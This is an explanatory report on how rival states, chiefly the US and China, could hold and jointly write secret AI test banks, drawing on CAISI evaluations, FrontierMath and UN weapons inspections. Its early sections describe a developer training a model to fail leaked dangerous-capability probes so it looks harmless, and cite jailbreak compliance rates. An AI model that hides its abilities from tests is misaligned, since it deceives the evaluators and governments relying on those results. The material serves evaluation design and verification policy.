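# Neutral custody and joint authorship of secret tests for AI testing between rival states

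## Why states distrust a secret test written by a rival

Developers, governments and independent researchers find out what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. They have to test it because training a large language model, the kind of system behind most current chatbots, adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can determine the model's abilities by reading those numbers. A *probe* is one test item, such as a question, a programming task or a simulated break-in at a company's network, together with the rule for scoring it. A tester who expects to test many models keeps a stock of secret probes, called a *probe bank*, and draws each test from it.

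Secret tests become a diplomatic matter when one state wants to run them on another's models. The United States and China both have companies at or near the frontier, and each has reason to ask whether the other's models would help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen. Each also has reason to doubt the answers the other's laboratories would give. The doubting state (the *testing state*) will therefore want to use its own tests and keep them secret. The state whose model is tested (the *tested state*) may then receive a bad result that it cannot check. Weapons inspectors, anti-doping laboratories and examination boards have faced similar disputes for decades and have built institutions to handle them, with neutral holders of the material, authors from both sides, second laboratories and appeals. As of early December 2026, no two rival states are known to have built such institutions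 for AI.

### Why testers hide their probes

A model gets better at whatever its developer trains it on, including test questions. If the questions are public, the developer can train on them deliberately, or by accident in text collected from the web, and the score then partly measures memory. On an ordinary public benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), the developer wants a high score, so the danger is that the model looks better than it is.

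A test for dangerous abilities reverses the incentive, because the developer or its government wants the model to look harmless. If it has seen the probes, it can train the model to refuse or fail them without changing the underlying ability.

A small leak does a good deal of damage. Suppose two states agree that a model may assist with at most 25% of a certain class of dangerous requests, and that a particular model in truth assists with 30%. Its developer has got hold of a fraction *f* of the probe bank and has trained the model to refuse exactly those probes. Leaving chance variation aside, a test drawn at random from the bank will measure

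30% × (1 − *f*).

At *f* = 1/6 the measured rate is 25%, and the model meets the limit. In a bank of 600 probes that takes 100 leaked ones. With a quarter of the bank leaked the measured rate falls to 22.5%, and the tester sees only a slightly better model than it expected. (If the refusals spread to similar requests outside the bank, the model has really become safer and the testing state has little to complain of. The trouble comes when they do not spread.)

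Using a probe can also leak it. A tester who reaches a model through the developer's online service sends every prompt to the developer's machines. Running a copy of the model on the tester's own hardware keeps the prompts private, but this requires the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, and most developers of the strongest models do not release them.

The tested state bears most of the disadvantages of secrecy. Its officials see the verdict but not the evidence behind it. They cannot check for a wrong answer key, a clumsy translation or a task that presumes familiarity with American software, and they cannot rerun the test. They also cannot tell from the scores whether the tester was honest. Publishing the test items afterwards would remove some of these doubts, but published items have to be replaced, so how often a tester can publish depends on how fast it can write new ones.

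### Slant, fault and pretext

A government that rejects a rival's test can mean three quite different things by it.

A rival's secret test can be slanted. Each probe may work as its author intended, while the set as a whole favours one side's models through the choice of subjects, the language of the prompts or the answers that count as right. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published results for three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Washington and Beijing would never agree on the answer key for that test, however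 careful the American graders were. The remedy is to have an *authoring panel* with members from both rivals and from third states write and review the probes, and to check statistically whether a model's results depend on which side wrote the question.

Or it can mean that some probes are faulty because the answer key is wrong, a file is missing, or a time limit cuts the model off in mid-task. These faults are usually accidental and can hurt either side. Correcting them takes a procedure and a specialist whom both states will allow to examine the disputed probe, run it again and, if the objection holds, remove it from the score.

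The remaining charge is that the test is a *pretext* for something else, such as gathering intelligence or manufacturing a violation. This could be true even if the probes are balanced and work perfectly. In the same 2025 evaluation, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak* (a way of phrasing a request that gets round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American reference models. That result is a useful warning to people choosing software, but the full transcripts would also show an intelligence service how to attack every product built on the model. To guard against pretext, the tested state needs control over who runs the test, what they may take away and how they may use it.

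These remedies cannot replace one another. A mixed panel of authors does not stop transcripts from reaching a spy agency, and a neutral vault does not correct slanted probes. Removing a broken item will not satisfy a government that thinks the test should never have happened. Tested states also have a motive to blur these complaints, because a government whose model has fairly failed can always allege that the test was a pretext, and no review of individual probes will refute that.

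### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The fullest public example of one rival's government testing the other's models is CAISI (2026), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's newest model, in April and published the results on 1 May. The model is *open-weight*, meaning that DeepSeek had released its weights, so CAISI could run it on rented cloud processors without asking anyone in China. This was a one-sided comparison of capability, not a treaty inspection, with no agreed limit for the model to break and no promise that Beijing could reply. It still shows how each of the charges would arise.

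DeepSeek's own technical report had put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then roughly two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | Named by CAISI as held out? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | software engineering | yes | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
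| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | abstract reasoning | yes | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cyber | no | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (imputed) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software engineering | no | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | natural sciences | no | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | natural sciences | no | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | no | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
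| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | no | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | no | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench, 33 on ARC-AGI-2 and 39 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The average gap on the other six benchmarks is 4 points, and there is no gap on one of the mathematics sets. The gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the cyber benchmark, is less certain because CAISI ran DeepSeek on only part of it and estimated the rest with a statistical model.

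CAISI said that two of the nine benchmarks were held out from developers, but press accounts were less precise. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said DeepSeek did worse "in private testing", as if that described the whole exercise. One of the held-out benchmarks, the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles in abstract reasoning), belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI noted that a limited number of third parties may have seen its tasks. CAISI built the other, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI also assembled CTF-Archive-Diamond, but from 285 hacking exercises on a platform that Arizona State University developed. PortBench is therefore the only one of the nine that the testing government both wrote and kept secret. Nobody outside CAISI can run it, and CAISI has so far promised to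 describe it but not to release its tasks.

DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, so that the hidden ones showed its real level, or the American tester may have chosen or written tasks that suit American models. The scores of GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, give some reason to doubt both explanations for the split in the table. It scored 41% on PortBench and 32% on the cyber set, almost the same as DeepSeek, and at least 90% on all the mathematics sets. Perhaps the mathematics sets are now too easy to show differences between models, while the harder benchmarks still show them.

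The comparison with Opus 4.6 does not fit that explanation. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 by a point or more on every mathematics set and on FrontierScience, but fell 16 points behind it on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Easy questions can hide a gap between models, but they do not usually reverse the ranking. The reversal could come from training on known tests, from slanted tests, or from the two companies working on different things. Outsiders cannot tell which from the scores alone, so someone would have to examine the probes.

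The headline figure also depends on how CAISI combined the benchmarks. It borrowed from *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI fitted the abilities to the whole record of successes and failures. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek 800. A 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly thirteen times DeepSeek's.

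In the fitting, CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject. Under that rule, the three benchmarks in the table on which DeepSeek did badly make up half of the total, while the three mathematics benchmarks make up a fifth. On the raw percentages, the average gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek is 14 points if all nine benchmarks count equally and 20 if all five subjects do. Weighting subjects equally is an ordinary, defensible choice. There was no authoring panel in this case, but a Chinese member of one would have asked why abstract reasoning should count as much as mathematics.

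CAISI offered two main safeguards, both good practice but limited. It had fixed its benchmark suite in advance, so it could not have dropped tests that came out well for DeepSeek. It could still have picked tests by their expected results, however, and the evidence that it fixed the suite early is its own statement. CAISI had also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to show that its copy of the model was running properly. But those questions have short answers, whereas PortBench and the cyber set are long tasks in which a model works through many steps with software tools, inside a control program and a spending limit that the tester sets. CAISI used the same control program and limits for every model, which is even-handed, but a common set-up can still suit one model better than another. It also acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench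 Verified, another long-task benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for reasons of this sort. The safeguards therefore leave the charge of fault open on PortBench and the cyber set, two of the three benchmarks where the gap was widest.

The Decoder questioned the tester's motives, remarking that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It compared CAISI's chart of a widening American lead with an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, which shows a fairly steady gap. The two sources disagree about the trend, but both put Chinese models behind American ones, and they roughly agree on DeepSeek V4 Pro's position. The check came from a company that had no connection to CAISI and could publish its own numbers, whereas PortBench has no such second source.

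### A tester with other jobs

The 2025 evaluation gives more grounds for suspecting a pretext than the 2026 one, mainly because of how the US government presented it. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". NIST stated that some of the private benchmarks came from partnerships with academic institutions and "other federal agencies", which it did not name. It said CAISI's tasks include assessing adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition, and described the office as a key element in its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

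CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, through NIST, and the department issues the rules restricting sales of advanced chips to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the department tightened those rules again in the week of the November 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Neither of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluations mentions export rules, and sharing a department doesn't prove a motive. But a state doesn't need proof to refuse a tester, and it will ask who gets the results. In this case, the department that measures Chinese models would also decide what hardware Chinese companies may buy.

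Bringing in a second government helps with some of this. In July 2026 the British and American testing offices jointly examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied mainly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks built on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the best earlier open-weight model at 24%. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, which the strongest models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. A laboratory in Beijing can repeat that part of the work because ExploitBench is public, but it can't easily repeat all of the conditions. The two offices tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off,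 which requires the developers' cooperation, and they ran only a selected set of tests on Kimi K3 because of what they called the specifics of its hosting.

A second team makes honest mistakes less likely. It does much less to guard against a biased test, or one used as a pretext, when it comes from a close ally of the first team's state and both teams' offices belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies.

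### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to make it a standing dialogue, hold another round in November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The White House described much the same outcome under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

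Testing entered the public agenda on 10 November, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, previewed the next summit in a speech in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quoted him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would describe methods without giving either state access to the other's models. The Chinese side had stressed other things. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television), listed three subjects for November, none of them joint testing: a common grading of AI risks, rules for notifying each other of incidents, and the participation of more countries.

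Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on 聯合新聞網, the site of Taiwan's United Daily News. Its results, if it went ahead as planned, were still unclear in early December.

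According to a 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and strategy, the September measures have no enforcement or verification mechanism and belong with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, such as the Washington–Moscow hotline. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

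Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors that appeared five days after the summit, discusses how a general goal for AI safety could become a claim that one state can check about another. It compares approaches that rely on human oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure, and acknowledges that these vary in maturity and need more research and testing. An exchange of best practices could do some of that work if the two sides used it to agree on what a fair probe looks like before either had a failed test to dispute.

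### What an arrangement has to deliver

For a tested state to accept a bad result from a secret test, the arrangement behind the test has to deliver four things.

Neither the developer nor its government may know the probes in advance. This is harder to ensure when the tested state's own experts help write them, because any of those experts could leak probes, and by the arithmetic above a few leaked probes are enough to compromise the test.

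The tested state must be able to check that the probes are fair. Reading every probe before the test would defeat the secrecy, so the state has to rely on people it trusts, on advance checks of a sample that the testers then retire, or on a right to inspect disputed probes afterwards.

Both states must accept the result, including the one that loses. They must therefore agree on scoring, weights and how to treat broken items before the first run, when neither knows which rules will help it. They could easily have agreed on CAISI's equal weighting of subjects in March, but could not have done so in May.

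The tester must also not gain anything else from the test, such as a catalogue of the model's weak points, a copy of its weights, or material for the next round of sanctions. This requirement conflicts with the previous one. The transcripts are the best evidence that a model broke a limit, and the tested state's lawyers will demand them, but they also show the testing state exactly how to make the model misbehave. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the modest US–China incident channel would last only as long as the two sides could protect the sensitive information it carried.

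## Choosing who holds the secret probes

A *custodian* must keep the probes secret from the time the authors finish them until a model is tested on them. The custodian may be a person, an institution or a locked machine. A dishonest custodian could give the probes to the tested state, swap hard probes for easy ones, or rig the selection of probes against one side. Even an honest custodian could lose the files to a hacker, which does the same damage as giving them away.

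The two states also have to decide how much the custodian does. A narrow custodian guards the files, logs who opens them and releases a sample on the agreed day, while laboratories elsewhere run the test. It needs a good vault and a few staff, but it can't tell whether a probe works. A broad custodian also runs the models and scores the answers, which takes engineers, substantial computing power and access to the developer's model. Most people who write about AI treaties assume the broad kind.

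Either kind of custodian has to satisfy both rivals, understand the probes, keep them from intelligence services, secure funding and start soon enough to be useful. It also needs legal protection. A court or a security ministry can order an ordinary institute to hand over the probes, and employees who refuse may go to prison. International organisations usually avoid this through *privileges and immunities*, a host government's promise that its police and courts will not interfere with the premises, the archives or the staff's official work.

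### A new international agency

In principle, the natural custodian is an agency that all states share. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals that researchers had published since 2023. In many of them, whether a developer may continue building or releasing a model depends on test results. Most of the proposals use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models to regulate.

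The proposals differ on who would do the testing. Scholefield and her co-authors would give the job to an international network of national AI safety institutes, which would audit the models and the developers' security and management, and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Robert Trager and others suggested in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies. Each government would supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check that it did so properly. This is less intrusive, but the testing state would again depend on the tested state's regulator.

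Other proposals would put the most powerful models in a single international laboratory and forbid anyone else to build them. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would set the limit at 10²³ operations, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's plan would set it at 10²⁴. Rival states would then have no frontier models of their own to test, but they would first have to give up their leading companies' main business. Both limits are lower than the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk".

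An agency's main advantage is its legal standing, since a treaty can give it immunities, a regular budget from its members and a staff that answers to no single government. But neither rival is asking for an agency that the other would join. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Two months earlier, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its seat, but the United States would be unlikely to leave its secret probes there.

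No existing UN body has a suitable mandate either. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but it assesses research and does not test models. A new inspectorate would take years to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and its inspectorate started work four years later, in 1997. An AI company can replace its main model several times in that time.

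In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board wrote that checks built into computer chips are especially attractive where it is hard to find a third-party auditor that everyone trusts. The board also listed a cheaper option than the agency, which is neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Two states could do that without a secretariat or a UN vote, though they would still have to agree on a site and on whose law applied there.

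### The Network of government testers

The closest existing body to the network that Scholefield and her co-authors had in mind is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", and the members said they would concentrate on the science of measurement.

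The Network would bring more expertise than any other candidate custodian. Its members have run joint tests, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recorded an agreement that tests should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but left open what information evaluators should share. Canada's institute later argued for "selective disclosure", in which testers explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material such as cyber or weapons datasets. Each member could follow that advice with its own files, but the Network has no common vault and no power to halt anyone's work.

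China is not a member of the Network, and it might not want to be, given how the United States describes its own role there. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests there. Inviting China wouldn't help much, since six of the other nine members are treaty allies of the United States.

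The Network's size is also a weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access to the bank has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If five people in one vault have access, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5% a year. If ten members each keep a copy and clear five people to read it, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The Network would therefore do better to let one member hold the bank.

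That member would probably be Britain. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public supercomputers, and it tests companies' models before release. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and AISI lists informing allied governments about new capabilities as one of its tasks. These ties would recommend AISI to American officials but give Chinese officials a reason to refuse it.

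The British institute also has far more money than the American centre. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary, Lee and Hedlin put the American centre's funding at $15 million a year and the British institute's at nearly $90 million. The British figure is consistent with the £66 million per financial year that AISI reports, which is $89 million at $1.35 to the pound.

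The American figure of $15 million looks too high for current spending. According to an April letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), the last appropriation set aside $10 million for the centre. In June, Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) put the level at $11 million and the request for the next fiscal year at $28 million. The $15 million probably comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce Justice Science and Related Agencies Report* (2026), which proposed "up to" that sum for fiscal 2027, partly for grants on chip security. The British office therefore has eight or nine times the American budget, rather than the six times implied by Lee and Hedlin's numbers. This ratio could change quickly. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in late November that House Republicans hoped to pass a bill before January that would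 give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

More money would not make the American centre more neutral, since Gates and Szakal tied the increase to America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also moved closer to the White House. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November that it had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, said three of its senior officials were to move there. Donald Trump's AI coordinator, Jay Clayton, is also Director of National Intelligence.

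### A third state, with Singapore as the example

A government that belongs to neither camp could hold the probes under an agreement with both. Singapore is the strongest candidate. It hosted the 2018 meeting between Trump and Kim Jong Un, and in April 2025 it hosted the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities with contributors from American and Chinese institutions. AISI noted that Singapore's own AI Safety Institute wrote the Network's July 2026 discussion of how to test whole AI systems as opposed to bare models.

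Singapore also has practice in protecting international institutions. Interpol, the international police organisation, opened a large centre there in 2015, and the secretariat of the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC has been there since the 1990s. China and the United States belong to both organisations. A small office for probes could have a similar host agreement, with inviolable premises and archives. Two governments and a host can negotiate such an agreement much faster than a global treaty, perhaps in a year or two.

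Both rivals could still object to Singapore. Beijing will point out that Singapore belongs to the Network, buys American fighter aircraft and lets US Navy ships use its base at Changi. Washington suspects that restricted Nvidia chips have passed through Singapore to China, and in February 2025 Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained some. These objections roughly balance, and the two rivals are unlikely to find a much more neutral custodian.

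The two rivals are also the most likely to try to steal the probes. In July 2025 Singapore's government disclosed that UNC3886, a hacking group that the security company Mandiant has linked to China, was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. A small state can guard one building well, but it would be up against two of the world's best-equipped intelligence services, and either rival could also apply pressure through trade.

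Switzerland is outside the Network and has hosted international bodies for over a century, so it might suit Beijing better. But a neutral location guarantees little. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries. Both rivals would want their own people at the site, whichever country hosted it.

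### A private holder, and the FrontierMath dispute

Private organisations already keep secret test items for models from many companies. In December 2024 MLCommons, an American consortium of companies and universities, published the first full version of AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers across twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons gave developers a practice set of prompts and kept about 12,000 others hidden for the official grades, so developers could prepare for the style of the test without seeing the prompts that would be graded.

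A body like this can start within months without a treaty. It may also attract Chinese participants, since Alibaba was among the founders of MLCommons. But AILuminate's prompts are mostly single questions to a chatbot, and a test for hacking or weapons skills needs long tasks and specialists with security clearances. When MLCommons tests closed models, its prompts pass through the developer's servers, which causes the leak described earlier. As an American non-profit, MLCommons also has to obey American courts and sanctions. In March 2023 the Commerce Department put Inspur, a Chinese server maker that regularly entered MLCommons's speed contests for AI hardware, on its trade blacklist.

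Funding causes a subtler problem, and the best-known example involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems announced in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and the leading models solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

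In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see most of them with their solutions. Several contributors said they had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

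Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated, but Epoch's reputation suffered because OpenAI stood to gain from a high score, had paid for the test, could read it, and had kept the arrangement quiet. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50. It also promised to tell future contributors who was paying and who would have access. In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch noted that differences in the model, the computing budget and the problem set could explain the gap.

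The withheld set is a sensible repair, but a small one. Suppose a model solves about 25% of the problems, and Epoch compares its score on 250 that the company has seen with its score on the 50 whose solutions it has not. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067.

The two scores would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In the earlier example of a 25% limit, the passing and failing models differed by five points, a difference that a comparison of this size would usually miss.

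A custodian between rival states should give its funders no right to read the probes and should publish its contracts from the start. Having funders pay equal shares would help, but it wouldn't make up for letting them read the probes. Commercial evaluators are still working out how to stay independent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a lopsided balance of power between outside testers and the companies they assess, along with possible conflicts of interest. Lee and Hedlin recommend that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors. That breaks the auditors' link to the developer, but between rival states it leaves open which government's agency would pay.

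### No shared custodian

The two states could also avoid having to choose who holds the probes. Each would write its own, test its own companies' models, and tell the other something about its methods. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He argues that enforceable binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, but that each country will act on safety for its own security, whatever the other does. He thinks talks should therefore help both countries do this better, and he would have them share approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control.

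Sharing is also dangerous because a description of how to test for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would judge each exchange by how much it improves safety compared with capability. For example, he thinks even an adversary should have a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He would keep chip export controls out of the talks because a government that offers safety work as a concession won't do it well.

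This is the only candidate that can start at once, and it fits the exchange of best practices that Scott Bessent described in November. Neither state hands over a probe or a model, so neither can call the other's test a pretext, but neither gets a result it can check. Although Sheehan accepts that American officials couldn't just take the word of Chinese counterparts who said they were testing for a risk, he argues that a long conversation makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. That is probably true, but such a conversation is evidence only of competence, and a government hiding a bad result from an excellent test would come across just as well. Sheehan himself says the approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

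It also requires a competent office on each side. Lee and Hedlin report that China has no equivalent of the American centre. Several ministries and agencies share supervision of AI, and some of them lack technical skill. Many of the best specialists work in research institutes that cannot compel a company to open its models. The American centre has the skills but little money, and has stopped publishing.

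With parallel testing, the two offices could still check their tests against each other by running their secret probes on the same open-weight model and exchanging only the scores. If the Americans found that the model assisted with 40% of dangerous requests and the Chinese found 12%, they would learn that their tests measured different things before either side accused the other. This method wouldn't work for the closed models that worry both governments most.

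### Which candidate to prefer

Competence is the easiest quality for a custodian to get from others, because one with a narrow role can leave the scoring to laboratories. Acceptance by both rivals is much harder to secure, and more funding will not produce it. That favours a small joint office in a third state, with Chinese, American and other staff, its own immunities, and no right for its funders to read the probes. Technical locks, including chips that run a test without showing anyone the probes, could reduce how much the rivals must trust the host. If such an office cost a tenth of AISI's budget, the two governments would each pay about $4.5 million a year, less than half of what the American centre gets now. An international agency would become the better choice if the two states agreed to permanent inspections. Until a joint office opens, parallel testing is the only option.

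For a custodian of the narrow kind, the five candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Acceptance by both rivals | Technical competence | Keeping secrets | Legal protection | Money | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New international agency | Low for now; Washington opposes central bodies | Has to recruit from nothing | Many member states, so many possible leaks | Strongest, by treaty | Regular dues, once states ratify | Several years |
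| The Network | Very low; China is outside | Highest | Good in one vault, poor with ten copies; close to allied intelligence | The host member's national law | £66 million a year at AISI; about $10 million at the US centre | Months |
| Third state (Singapore) | The best of the shared holders, though both have objections | Moderate; can borrow more | Small staff, but a target for both rivals | Strong, with a host agreement | Small; the rivals can split it | One to two years |
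| Private body (MLCommons) | Doubtful; some Chinese companies have taken part | Good on chatbot prompts, thinner on weapons and hacking | Depends on the funders' rights and on where the model runs | Weak against courts and sanctions | Members, donors or clients | Months |
| No shared custodian | High, since neither gives anything up | Uneven; China has no central testing office | Strong against the rival | Each state's own secrecy laws | Existing budgets | Immediate |

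## How neutral inspection bodies have been refused, penetrated and accused

Weapons inspectorates have long had much the same protections a joint probe office would have, but governments have still put spies among their staff, turned their inspectors away and shut them down. The problems in Iraq, Iran and Syria had different sources. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, have inspected each other's nuclear sites for more than thirty years with few disputes.

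### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check everything except the nuclear work. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying their salaries.

Iraq complained for years that the United States was using the inspections to spy. In January 1999 two American newspapers reported that this was true, and the Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, American agencies had intercepted the coded radio traffic of the Iraqi security services, which both hid weapons and guarded Saddam Hussein. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Americans gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the part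 relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The newspapers reported that this material had helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

In March 1999, The Washington Post described another operation that UNSCOM had not asked for (Gellman, 1999). UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and from March 1996 a chain of radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in them to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. This was ordinary military traffic, of no use in the search for banned weapons. An American official said Washington had not wanted to depend on a multinational body for its access.

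The evidence for the hidden antennas is good but not conclusive. Gellman relied on unnamed officials and classified documents. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed. But American spokesmen, who had earlier denied planting agents in the teams, declined to repeat the denial. UNSCOM technicians had picked up unexplained bursts of radio signals when American spy planes flew over but could not trace them, and the commission lacked the skills to check the equipment it was running.

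Iraq had banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, so the spying reports did not cause its refusal to cooperate. UNSCOM left just before the December strikes. The reports did make it much harder to send UNSCOM back. In March 1999 a UN panel advised using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan, as Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. On 17 December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC.

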